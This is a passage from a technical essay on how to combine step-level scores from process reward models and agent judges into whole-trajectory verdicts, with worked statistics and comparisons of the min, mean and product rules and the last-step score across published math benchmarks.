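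Dependence can also make false fails more common than independence predicts. A judge that always flags exactly one step as the error has a step false-alarm rate of 2% on good 50-step trajectories, but it fails every one of them. If only the average step rate of 2% is known, the false-fail rate at 50 steps could be anywhere from 2% to 100%.

There is some evidence that repeated checks of a mathematical proof make the same errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) rejected a proof if any of several checks found an error. A single check by GPT-5-mini rejected 7.7% of the proofs labelled good. Twelve independent checks at that rate would reject 62%. The twelve checks in the study achieved a balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on good and bad proofs, of 0.87. This is possible only if they rejected at most 23% of the good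 proofs, so different checks must often have rejected the same ones.

Huang and colleagues also tried a version that checks the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters. It raised the rejection rate from about 68% to 84% for proofs labelled bad, and from 7.7% to 14.3% for proofs labelled good. When they reviewed 20 proofs that were labelled good but rejected by GPT-5-mini, they found critical errors in 10, minor errors in 6 and a mistake by the judge in only 4. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge was mistaken in 18 of 20. A measured false-alarm rate can therefore include errors by the human labellers, which don't become rarer when the judge improves.

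Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found that errors cluster even more strongly in programs that language models write to check agents' work. In the records they analysed, 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. One program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup and it treated any unlisted call as a violation. These errors cluster by task instead of by trajectory, so an average over many tasks would hide that some tasks are impossible to pass.

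Repeating a judgment also helps little when the repeats miss the same errors. Mohammadi sampled the 14-billion-parameter step judge three times on each run and took a majority vote. The vote missed 42 of 50 runs in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise, and in 32 of those, none of the three samples had flagged anything. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that the votes of ten judges carried as much evidence as 3.51 independent votes, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

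### Testing for shared causes

The simplest way to test whether a judge's errors are independent is to run it on trajectories known to be good. If they are independent, about 1 − (1 − a)^n of n-step trajectories should have at least one flag, where a is the chance of wrongly flagging a good step. A much lower share indicates that the errors cluster, while a higher one suggests that flags are spread more evenly than chance would produce.

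Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, developed a more formal test for panels of judges. Nine language models classified how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would all have been right on about 29 pairs and all wrong on fewer than one. To check whether hard pairs explained the pattern, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among sentence pairs of similar difficulty. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391 in the real data and 0.060 after shuffling, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached the real value.

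The method also works for steps. Shuffling the flags at each step position among good trajectories of the same length and similar difficulty preserves how often the judge flags each position but breaks any link between flags in the same trajectory. If the real data contain more trajectories with no flags, and more with many flags, than the shuffled data do, the false alarms share causes.

Kohli also converts the average correlation φ into an effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges. For the nine models, this gives 2.18. Putting an effective number of steps calculated the same way into the false-fail formula wouldn't give a reliable result, because the false-fail rate can differ even when the average false-alarm rate and correlation are the same. In the example where one trajectory in ten has all the false alarms, φ is 0.18 and the false-fail rate at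 50 steps is 10%. If the judge's false-alarm rate instead varied smoothly between trajectories, following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, the false-fail rate would be 21% at 50 steps and 30% at 200.

It is therefore safer to measure false fails directly, on whole trajectories of the lengths the judge will face. Labels for whole trajectories are also more consistent than labels for individual steps. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators worked separately on 18 scientific solutions. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a solution contained an error, but 0.434 on which step was the first wrong one.

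### Longer work may really be worse

The solver's errors accumulate over long trajectories as well as the judge's, so a higher rejection rate on them may come from the solver. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and so completes the whole task only about 60% of the time.

Solvers' errors cluster too. In the Hard2Verify data, Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right and produced 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. If its errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. Part of the clustering comes from the labelling, which counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake. Length is also tied to difficulty. *VisualPRM* (2025) found that the step error rate rose after the first three steps in solutions to problems with images, and attributed this to harder problems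 needing more steps.

If bad runs are longer, the any-failure rule can make a judge with no skill appear to have some. Suppose the judge flags 2% of steps at random, good runs have 10 steps and bad runs have 50. The rule then rejects 18% of the good runs and 64% of the bad ones. Length does predict failure in some settings. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) counted 707 agent runs that exceeded their step budget, and human annotators had labelled 94% of them as failures. But Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that failing runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks and slightly shorter on retail tasks. Comparing good and bad runs of the same length separates the judge's skill from the effect of length.

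### How many failed verdicts are right?

The share of failed verdicts that are right also depends on how common bad trajectories are. If π is the share of trajectories that are bad, d is the share of bad ones rejected and f is the false-fail rate, then

share of failed verdicts that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When half of all trajectories are bad and each bad one has one bad step, 80% of the independent judge's fail verdicts are correct at 10 steps and 58% at 50. If only 5% of trajectories are bad, the figures are 18% and 7%. At 200 steps, the share of fail verdicts that are correct is almost equal to π, the share of trajectories that are bad, so a fail verdict gives almost no information about the trajectory.

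A verifier's rejections are less often right when few runs are invalid. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested a verifier that read the last few messages of customer-service runs. It rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs and 16 of 92 correct ones, so 84% of its rejections were right. If only 5% of runs were invalid, the same error rates would make 15% of its rejections right. Naagarajan and Streif's detector was set to flag 10% of good runs. At that setting, 25% of its alerts would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be right if 1% failed.

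Some published error rates depend on how many of the judged proofs are good. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) defines its false-rejection rate as the share of rejected proofs that a human accepts, which is 1 minus the share of fail verdicts that are right. This rate would change if the same verifier judged a better or worse set of proofs. The false-fail rate need not change, because it counts only good proofs.

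When the solver's errors accumulate, fail verdicts can be right more often on longer trajectories even as the judge becomes less useful. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being bad, and the judge has the same 2% false-alarm and 30% miss rates as before. As trajectories grow from 10 to 50 to 200 steps, the share that are bad rises from 10% to 39% to 87%, and the share of fail verdicts that are right rises from 30% to 48% to 87%. At 200 steps, the rule rejects more than 99% of trajectories, so its rejections are right about as often as if it rejected every one.

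## When does the minimum detect more than the mean, and when less?

Many step judges give graded scores instead of flags. Whether the minimum or the mean of these scores detects more bad trajectories depends on how many steps are bad and how far their scores fall. A fair comparison requires equal false-fail rates, because any rule can catch more bad trajectories by rejecting more good ones. In the calculations below, we set each rule's cut-off separately for each trajectory length so that it rejects 5% of good trajectories.

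### A model of noisy scores

Let xᵢ be the standardized score of step i, which is the judge's score minus the average for good steps, divided by the standard deviation among good steps. In the model, xᵢ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for good steps and −d for bad steps. The average bad step therefore scores d standard deviations below the average good step. A trajectory has n steps, of which m are bad, and for now the noise on different steps is independent. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

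The shift d measures how well the judge separates good steps from bad ones. A good step outscores a bad one 98% of the time when d is 3, but only 76% of the time when d is 1.

Scores between 0 and 1 can't be exactly normal, but their log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), may be approximately normal. Switching to log-odds keeps scores in the same order, so the min rule gives the same verdicts on either scale, but the mean rule may give different ones.

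### One plain error

The min rule fails a trajectory if any xᵢ is below −t. A good trajectory passes with probability Φ(t)^n, so a false-fail rate of 5% requires

Φ(t) = 0.95^(1/n)

A bad step passes with probability Φ(t − d). The share of bad trajectories that the rule detects is therefore

detection by the minimum = 1 − Φ(t)^(n − m) × Φ(t − d)^m

For the mean rule, the average of n good scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the cut-off is −1.645/√n. Bad steps lower the expected average to −md/n. Measured in standard deviations of the average, this is a shift of md/√n, which gives

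detection by the mean = Φ(md/√n − 1.645)

With one bad step and d = 3, the results are:

| Steps | Cut-off distance t | Chance that the bad step passes | Detection by the minimum | Detection by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.088 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 2.568 | 0.333 | 68% | 24% |
| 100 | 3.283 | 0.612 | 42% | 9% |

At 100 steps, for example, the other 99 steps all pass with probability 0.950, so the minimum detects 1 − 0.950 × 0.612, or 42%. About 3 of those 42 percentage points come from false alarms on good steps.

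Both rules get worse as trajectories get longer. The minimum needs a stricter cut-off because a longer trajectory has more good steps that could score low by chance. The mean dilutes the error, so at 100 steps one bad step lowers the average by only 0.03, while noise alone moves it by about 0.1.

### Many faint errors

If 30 of the 100 steps are bad but d is only 1, the mean's shift is 30 × 1 / √100 = 3, and it detects Φ(3 − 1.645), or 91%. The minimum's cut-off is still −3.283, and a bad step falls below it only 1.1% of the time. All 30 bad steps pass with probability 0.713 and all 70 good ones with probability 0.965, so the minimum detects 1 − 0.713 × 0.965, or 31%.

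At a given length, the mean's detection rate depends only on the total shift, md. The minimum's detection rate also depends on how that total is divided among the steps. Each row below has 100 steps and a total shift of 30.

| Bad steps | Shift of each | Detection by the mean | Detection by the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 91% | 99% |
| 15 | 2 | 91% | 80% |
| 30 | 1 | 91% | 31% |

As the trajectory grows, the mean's shift of md/√n shrinks if the number of errors stays fixed, but grows in proportion to √n if errors make up a fixed share of the steps. With 30% of steps bad and d = 1, going from 10 steps to 100 raises the mean's detection rate from 24% to 91%, but the minimum's only from 19% to 31%.

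The minimum's cut-off moves out slowly as the number of steps n increases, roughly as √(2 ln n). This approximation gives 2.1 at 10 steps, 3.0 at 100 and 5.3 at a million, compared with exact values of t of 2.6, 3.3 and 5.3. To catch a single bad step half the time, the minimum needs a shift of about 2.5 at 10 steps and 3.2 at 100, while the mean needs 5.2 and 16.4.

Noisier scores have a smaller d, which reduces the minimum's advantage over the mean even when errors are rare. If one of 100 steps is bad and d is 1, the minimum detects 6.0% of bad trajectories and the mean detects 6.1%, both barely above the 5% of good trajectories that they reject.

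Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained judges to score each step of a solution for validity and for redundancy, where a redundant step is correct but makes no progress. They report that the minimum was clearly better than the mean for finding solutions with wrong steps. For redundancy, high scores are bad, so they compared the mean with the maximum instead, and the mean did better with all seven versions of their judge, by 0.5 to 2.7 points of AUROC. They suggest that the redundancy scores were less accurate and that averaging reduced the noise. The size of the minimum's advantage on wrong steps is uncertain, because the columns for the minimum and the mean repeat figures that another table in the paper gives for a different comparison.

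### Between rare and common errors

Statisticians study the same problem as the detection of sparse and dense signals, often in genetics, where researchers test whether any of thousands of genes differ between patients and healthy people. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares a test based on the largest deviation with one based on the sum of squared deviations. To detect a single effect among n measurements, the largest-deviation test needs an effect of about √(2 ln n), and the sum-of-squares test needs one of order n^(1/4). At 10,000 measurements, these are 4.3 and 10. The plain mean would need an effect of order √n, or 100, because it gives large deviations no extra weight.

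They also worked out that, as n becomes large, the sum of squares is close to the best possible test when at least about √n of the measurements carry an effect, and the largest deviation is close to the best when no more than about n^(1/4) do. For 100 steps, this would mean at least 10 bad steps for the sum of squares and at most 3 for the largest deviation. Because the theory describes very long lists, these numbers are only a rough guide for trajectories.

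Neither test is optimal between those limits, and a simple rule can do better than both. If a bad trajectory has 10 bad steps out of 100 and d = 2, the minimum detects 67% of bad trajectories and the mean 64%, at a 5% false-fail rate. A rule that fails any trajectory with at least six steps scoring below −2 detects 76% and falsely fails only 2.7%. Its false-fail rate is low because a good step scores below −2 only 2.3% of the time, so a good trajectory has 2.3 such steps on average.

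The rule worked well because −2 was a suitable cutoff for the count, but a user would not normally know which cutoff to use. Higher criticism searches for one. Donoho and Jin (2004) developed this method in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the difference between the two counts in standard deviations. Here it is −0.43, so the results give no sign of a real effect.

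Donoho and Jin's version repeats this comparison at every significance level up to a limit and keeps the largest result. Applied to a trajectory, the steps are:

1. For each possible cut-off, count the steps that score below it.
2. Subtract the number expected if every step were good.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of that number.
4. Take the largest value over all the cut-offs, and fail the trajectory if it is too large.

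Donoho and Jin prove that, for very long lists with sparse effects, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, without requiring the number or size of the effects as inputs. The minimum achieves this only when effects are very rare. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that higher criticism is also optimal when effects are dense.

In a later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated data sets of a million measurements, with a shift of 2 in about 1,000 of them. Higher criticism separated these data sets well from pure noise. Under the normal model, the minimum would detect 39% of the data sets and the mean 64%.

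Trying many cut-offs makes a large value more likely to arise by chance. In the review's simulations with 1,000 measurements, the result must exceed about 4.8 standard deviations to keep false alarms at 5%. The threshold is about 3.2 for a modified version that skips any cut-off beyond which one measurement or fewer would fall by chance on average, and about 1.6 for a single cut-off chosen in advance. The search may therefore have little or no advantage over simpler rules for a trajectory with a few dozen steps.

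### What the product adds

The product falls as steps are added, even when nothing goes wrong, so a long clean trajectory can fail a fixed cut-off. If a judge gives 0.98 to every step of a clean trajectory, the product is 0.503 after 34 steps and 0.493 after 35. With a cut-off of 0.5, the trajectory fails at step 35.

Variation in real scores only slightly blurs the length at which the product starts rejecting good trajectories. Suppose that −log s for good steps is exponentially distributed with mean 0.02, which gives an average score of about 0.98. At a cut-off of 0.5, the product rejects 0.3% of good trajectories at 20 steps, about half at 35 and 99% at 50. To keep that rate at 5%, the cut-off would have to be 0.73 at 10 steps and 0.10 at 100.

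Once the cut-off is adjusted for length, the product is no longer too strict. It is then a test on the sum of the log scores, which differs from the mean because the logarithm gives very low scores extra weight. The natural logarithm is −0.02 for a score of 0.98, −0.69 for 0.5 and −6.9 for 0.001, so a single score of 0.001 lowers the product as much as 342 steps at 0.98.

A single low score can decide the minimum or the product, which is dangerous when the judge is overconfident. Suppose a sound 40-step trajectory has 39 scores of 0.999 and one false alarm at 0.001, while a second trajectory has 35 scores of 0.999 and five bad steps scored 0.3 each. The product is 0.0010 for the sound trajectory and 0.0023 for the bad one, so one mistaken score outweighs five real errors. The minimum also ranks the sound trajectory lower, at 0.001 against 0.3, but the mean ranks it higher, at 0.974 against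 0.912. Raising every score below 0.05 to 0.05 corrects the product's ranking, because the sound trajectory's product rises to 0.048. The minimum still ranks the sound trajectory lower, at 0.05 against 0.3.

Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, also adds logarithms, but of p-values instead of raw scores. Here, a step's p-value is the share of good steps that score at least as low, so a very small p-value suggests that the step is bad. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) compares the significance levels that six such methods produce from the same two p-values, and finds that Fisher's method and the minimum respond most to the smaller one.

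Under the normal model with a 5% false-fail rate, Fisher's method detects one plain error (d = 3) about 50% of the time among 10 steps and 15% among 100. This is better than the mean but worse than the minimum. With 30 faint errors among 100 steps, it detects an error about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the mean. Giving low scores extra weight helps here because most of the steps are still good, so a low score is stronger evidence of an error than an average score is evidence of no error.

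Fisher's method can miss errors when they are rare and the list is very long. Donoho and Jin prove that it then fails to separate lists with a few real effects from lists with none, if fewer than about √n of the n measurements carry an effect and each effect is at most √(2 ln n). The sum includes noise from every measurement, so the few real effects are too small a part of it to detect.

*On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022) compared rules on lists closer in length to many trajectories. The simulations used 10 to 80 normally distributed measurements, shifted 10% to 70% of them, and allowed 1% false alarms. The tests counted deviations in both directions, so the exact results don't carry over to a judge whose bad steps only score low. Fisher's method was best when more than half of the measurements were shifted. When fewer than 30% were,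 adaptive versions that add up only the smallest p-values were much better. The minimum was among the best only when very few measurements were shifted, such as one in ten, and even then some adaptive versions came close to it.

One of those versions, adaptive Fisher, resembles the mean of the k lowest scores, except that the data determine k. For each possible k, it adds up the k smallest log p-values and computes the probability of a sum at least that low if nothing were wrong. It then keeps the smallest of these probabilities.

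Fang and colleagues also applied both methods to 8,932 mouse genes, looking for genes whose activity changes with age in any of 16 tissues. Fisher's method found 576 genes and the adaptive version found 452, with 379 in common. The genes that only Fisher's method found tended to change in more tissues, which shows that the choice of rule affects which kind of effect a test finds. The counts aren't detection rates, because nobody knows which of these genes are truly linked to age. A combination of the two methods found 598 genes, and in all the simulations it stayed close to the better of the two. Adding the minimum as a third component improved detection of a single effect but sharply reduced detection of frequent effects.

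### The best possible rule

If the score distributions of good and bad trajectories are known exactly, a theorem called the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best rule. Among all rules with the same false-fail rate, none detects more bad trajectories than one that rejects when the likelihood ratio is high:

L = (probability density of these scores if the trajectory is bad) / (density if it is good)

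For a single step in the normal model, dividing the two densities gives

r(x) = exp(−dx − d²/2)

With d = 3, a score of −3 has a ratio of 90, which means a bad step is 90 times as likely as a good one to produce it. A score of 0 has a ratio of 0.011.

Suppose first that every step of a bad trajectory is bad. The scores are independent, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

log L = log r(x₁) + … + log r(xₙ) = −d(x₁ + … + xₙ) − nd²/2

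Only the sum of the scores varies between trajectories of the same length, so the mean is the best rule. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy derive the same result for tests with normal data. If the scores aren't normal, the log ratios still add, but they may no longer be proportional to the scores. If −log s is exponentially distributed, as in the drifting-product example, and has a larger mean throughout a bad trajectory, each log ratio is a linear function of log s, so the best rule is the product with a cut-off that changes with length.

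Now suppose that exactly one step is bad and could equally well be any of the n. The likelihood of the scores is an average over the possible positions, which gives

L = (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ)) / n

The best rule now adds the ratios themselves, not their logarithms. With d = 3, a score of −3.3 has 49 times the ratio of a score of −2, so the lowest score usually accounts for most of the sum, and the best rule is close to the minimum. When d is very small, r(x) is almost a straight line over the usual range of scores, so the sum ranks trajectories much as the mean does, and the minimum loses its advantage on a single faint error.

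Heard and Rubin-Delanchy are more critical of the minimum. They show that it is exactly optimal in an odd case, where one p-value is surprisingly small and all the others are drawn so that none can be smaller, and they conclude that it is very hard to justify in practice. But their simulations cover only cases in which every test has a real effect, and the minimum should do badly there. The minimum can also be nearly optimal without being exactly optimal, as Donoho and Jin prove for very rare effects.

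If each step of a bad trajectory is independently bad with probability ε, the best rule sums log(1 − ε + ε r(xᵢ)) over the steps. With ε = 0.1 and d = 2, a score of 0 contributes −0.09, a score of −2 contributes 0.49 and a score of −3 contributes 1.85. Each ordinary score barely changes the total, but several low scores together raise it, which is why counting the steps below −2 worked well in the earlier example.

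The likelihood ratio also shows how much weight a near-zero score deserves. Suppose a judge gives scores below 0.01 to one in 500 good steps and one in 10 bad steps. If the exact value below 0.01 carries no further information, every such score has a ratio of 50 and adds 3.9 to log L. But a score of 0.000001 lowers the log of the product about three times as much as a score just below 0.01, although both are equally strong evidence of a bad step.

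Using the ratio requires knowing how common and how large the errors are, and Donoho and Jin warn that the test may fail if these values are wrong. The sums above also require independent scores. Sadhuka and colleagues don't assume independence for agent runs. They use labelled runs to estimate the ratio for the whole sequence of scores.

### Noise that every step shares

Averaging reduces noise only if the errors on different steps tend to cancel. A shared cause, such as a misread task, can lower every score, and the average goes down by the same amount. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise on any two steps. Then

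variance of the mean = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

Only the second term shrinks as the trajectory grows. With ρ = 0.2 and 100 steps, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.46, compared with 0.10 for independent noise. A cut-off set for independent noise would then reject 36% of good trajectories instead of 5%.

The next table resets each cut-off to restore the 5% false-fail rate. All trajectories have 100 steps.

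| Errors | Rule | Detection if ρ = 0 | Detection if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 faint (d = 1) | Mean | 91% | 16% |
| 30 faint (d = 1) | Minimum | 31% | 26% |
| One plain (d = 3) | Mean | 9% | 6% |
| One plain (d = 3) | Minimum | 42% | 42% |

With shared noise, the minimum detects more than the mean even when the errors are many and faint. If 30% of the steps are bad, the mean's detection rate stays below 17% however many steps there are. A correlation of only 0.01 would lower the mean's detection rate at 100 steps from 91% to 69%.

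Shared noise hurts the minimum less than the mean because a moderate shift in every score rarely pushes a good step past a distant cut-off. It can even make a rare error easier to find if we subtract the trajectory's average from each score, which cancels the shared part and leaves only the smaller individual noise. In the example with one plain error, this raises the minimum's detection rate from 42% to about 54%.

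More general results also show that correlation can make sparse signals easier to detect. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) finds that independent noise is the hardest case, and develops a version of higher criticism that uses the correlation. Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, study noise with the same correlation between every pair of measurements. They find that strong correlation makes detection easier, moderate correlation makes it harder and weak correlation makes no difference.

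Subtracting the average also removes real evidence when errors are widespread. If all 100 steps are bad and their scores all shift by the same amount, the subtraction removes the entire shift. Nobody could tell from these scores alone whether the judge was harsh or the work was poor throughout.

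## Which rule picks the best mathematical solution, and why do studies disagree?

Researchers usually compare combining rules by best-of-N selection on mathematics problems, where a program can check the selected solution's final answer. Some of these studies have favoured the product, others the minimum or the last step's score. Much of the disagreement arises because different PRMs' scores mean different things, and many of the reported gaps are too small to show that one rule is better than another.

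### Early comparisons, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Their labellers could mark a step as neutral, for example when it was valid but a poor suggestion, so the researchers had to decide whether a neutral step counted as right. They tried both options with two rules:

| Neutral steps count as | Product | Minimum |
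|---|---|---|
| Right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

They called the differences minor and chose the product, counting neutral steps as right.

The gap between 78.2% and 77.6% is three problems out of 500. This evidence favors the product most strongly if the rules differed in success on only three problems and the product succeeded on all three. Even then, two equally good rules would produce a 3–0 split one way or the other a quarter of the time by chance. On 500 problems, a gap must be at least six problems, or 1.2 points, to be significant at the 5% level in a sign test, and larger if each rule succeeds on some problems where the other fails.

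The rules may also have given similar results because N was so large. With 1,860 candidates, the winner probably has a score near 1 on every step. Call 1 − sᵢ the doubt about step i. When every score is near 1, the product is roughly 1 minus the total doubt, while the minimum is exactly 1 minus the largest doubt. The two rules rank such candidates differently only when small doubts are spread over many steps.

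Sun and colleagues tested seven rules in 2024, including the maximum, the last step and averages of the odds and log-odds. The product consistently did well in weighted voting and the minimum did well in best-of-N selection, so they used each rule for that purpose. They published these results only as curves, so the gaps between rules are hard to measure.

One of their examples suggests why the product suits voting. A robot travels 1 kilometre in 2.5 hours, and the problem asks how far it goes in 90 seconds. Simple majority voting picks the wrong answer, because 139 of the sampled solutions gave 36 metres and only 99 gave the correct 10 metres. Weighted voting picks the correct answer, with a total of 23.7 for 10 metres against 11.3 for 36 metres. One of the wrong solutions scored only 0.000067. A wrong answer can win a weighted vote if many solutions reach it with moderate scores, and the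 product prevents this by pushing the scores of solutions with several doubtful steps close to zero.

Sun and colleagues also found that scoring a solution by its last step worked poorly with PRMs trained on human step labels, but much better with PRMs trained on automatically generated labels. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, used automatic labels and found that the last step beat both the minimum and the product. They suspected the labels were the reason, because theirs estimated the chance of success instead of marking steps right or wrong. They also wrote that earlier work had found the minimum best, although Lightman and colleagues' highest figure was for the product.

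### How Monte Carlo labelling works

Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate labels by completing partial solutions, a method called Monte Carlo labelling. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba did it:

1. Collect about 500,000 problems with known answers, and have language models write six to eight solutions to each.
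2. Split each solution into steps at the blank lines.
3. Cut the solution off after a step, and have a model complete it eight times from there.
4. Count how many of the eight completions reach the right answer.
5. Turn the count into a label. A soft label is the share of completions that were right. A hard label is 1 if at least one was right and 0 if none was.

Here is an invented solution with a sign error in its third step:

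| Step | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation correctly | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simplifies it correctly | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Makes a sign error | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The first step is correct, but its soft label is only 0.5 because the model often makes mistakes later. The third step is wrong, but its hard label is 1 because the model corrected the error in one completion. Both kinds of label depend on whether completions from that step reach the right answer, so they are value labels. A human labeller who marks the sign error as wrong gives a correctness label.

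The labels also depend on the model that completes the solutions. If each completion succeeds with probability v, a step receives a hard label of 1 with probability

1 − (1 − v)^8

This probability is 90% when v is 0.25 but 34% when v is 0.05. So if the model solves a problem one time in twenty, a correct first step would be labelled wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Nothing is left to complete after the last step, so that step's label only records whether the answer is right. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on the same information.

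### Why the labels affect the choice of rule

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that multiplying correctness scores or taking their minimum is reasonable, but that for value scores it is better to use the last step's score, since each value score already takes account of the steps before it.

The following invented example shows how early value scores can mislead best-of-N selection. Two solutions to the same problem have three steps each, and the PRM gives value scores:

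| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, by an unusual method | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, by a standard method | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.294 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Only the last-step rule picks the right solution. The score of 0.3 is low because the solver rarely succeeds with the unusual method, but that no longer matters once this attempt has succeeded.

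The product and the minimum make this mistake only because the PRM's scores are still uncertain at the end. With perfect value scores, a right solution would end at 1 without ever scoring 0, while a wrong one would end at 0. The product, the minimum and the last step would then all rank every right solution above every wrong one. The mean might not, because a wrong solution with scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 averages 0.6, while a right one with 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 averages 0.5.

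The case against multiplying step scores is weaker with hard labels, which record whether success still looks possible rather than how likely it is. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also removed every step after the first one labelled 0 from their training data. A PRM trained this way learns how often a step is labelled 1 when all the earlier steps were. By the chain rule, the product of these scores estimates the probability that every step is labelled 1, including the last, whose label shows whether the answer is correct. This is close to what the conditional reward model described earlier does by design. The argument for using only the last step's score therefore applies best to soft labels, which Snell and colleagues used, with 16 completions per step.

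A comparison by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues fits this reading, but the evidence is indirect because they varied the training labels and not the rule. They trained two PRMs on the same Monte Carlo data, one with hard labels and one with soft labels, and multiplied each PRM's step scores to score a solution. In best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks, the hard-label PRM reached 65.5% and the soft-label PRM reached 64.4%. Both had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution, as marked by experts.

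Using the last step's score as the verdict does poorly with human labels for a different reason. A PRM trained on correctness labels should score the last step highly if that step is right, even if an earlier error has already made the answer wrong. Lightman and colleagues' labels also stop at the first wrong step, so a PRM trained on them has no examples of how to score the steps after an error.

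Sun and colleagues measured how far the two abilities can separate. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on whether a step was right and on whether a whole solution had the right answer:

| Training labels | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Human step labels | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Both | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The model trained on both kinds of labels learned to judge each step and, at the end, the answer. Its last score is therefore partly a value score, and the last-step rule worked much better with this model than with the PRM trained on step labels alone.

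### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared the last-step, product and minimum rules for 11 PRMs. They used each PRM to choose among eight solutions per problem, written by a Qwen model with either 7 billion or 72 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks for seven of the PRMs.

| PRM | Source of labels | Last, 7B | Product, 7B | Min, 7B | Last, 72B | Product, 72B | Min, 72B |
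|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
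| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, checked by a language model | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** | 68.0 | 67.7 | **69.6** |

The researchers conclude that the last step is significantly better for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, and that the reverse holds for labels from humans or a language model. The averages don't support the claim about Monte Carlo labels. For the four PRMs with plain Monte Carlo labels, the last step comes first in only one of eight comparisons and the product in six.

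One benchmark, MMLU STEM, accounts for much of this result. It consists of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. When the 72B model wrote the solutions, the RLHFlow-Mistral PRM scored 67.1% on this benchmark with the last step and 83.4% with the product, and RLHFlow-Deepseek scored 71.7% and 84.6%. If we average only the other six benchmarks, the last step comes first in five of the eight comparisons.

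The last-step rule also did badly on a separate group of Chinese benchmarks, again ranking first in one of eight comparisons. With solutions from the 7B model, most of its shortfall came from college-entrance questions, some of which are multiple-choice. The answer format may be the cause, since the last line of a multiple-choice solution may contain little more than a letter, but the researchers didn't test this.

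The second half of their conclusion fits the averages better. Using the last step's score was the worst of the three rules for both solvers, both with the PRM trained on human labels and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. To train the Qwen model, the team kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This filter, which had removed about 60% of the data in an earlier trial, brings the labels closer to correctness labels, for which the product and the minimum make more sense.

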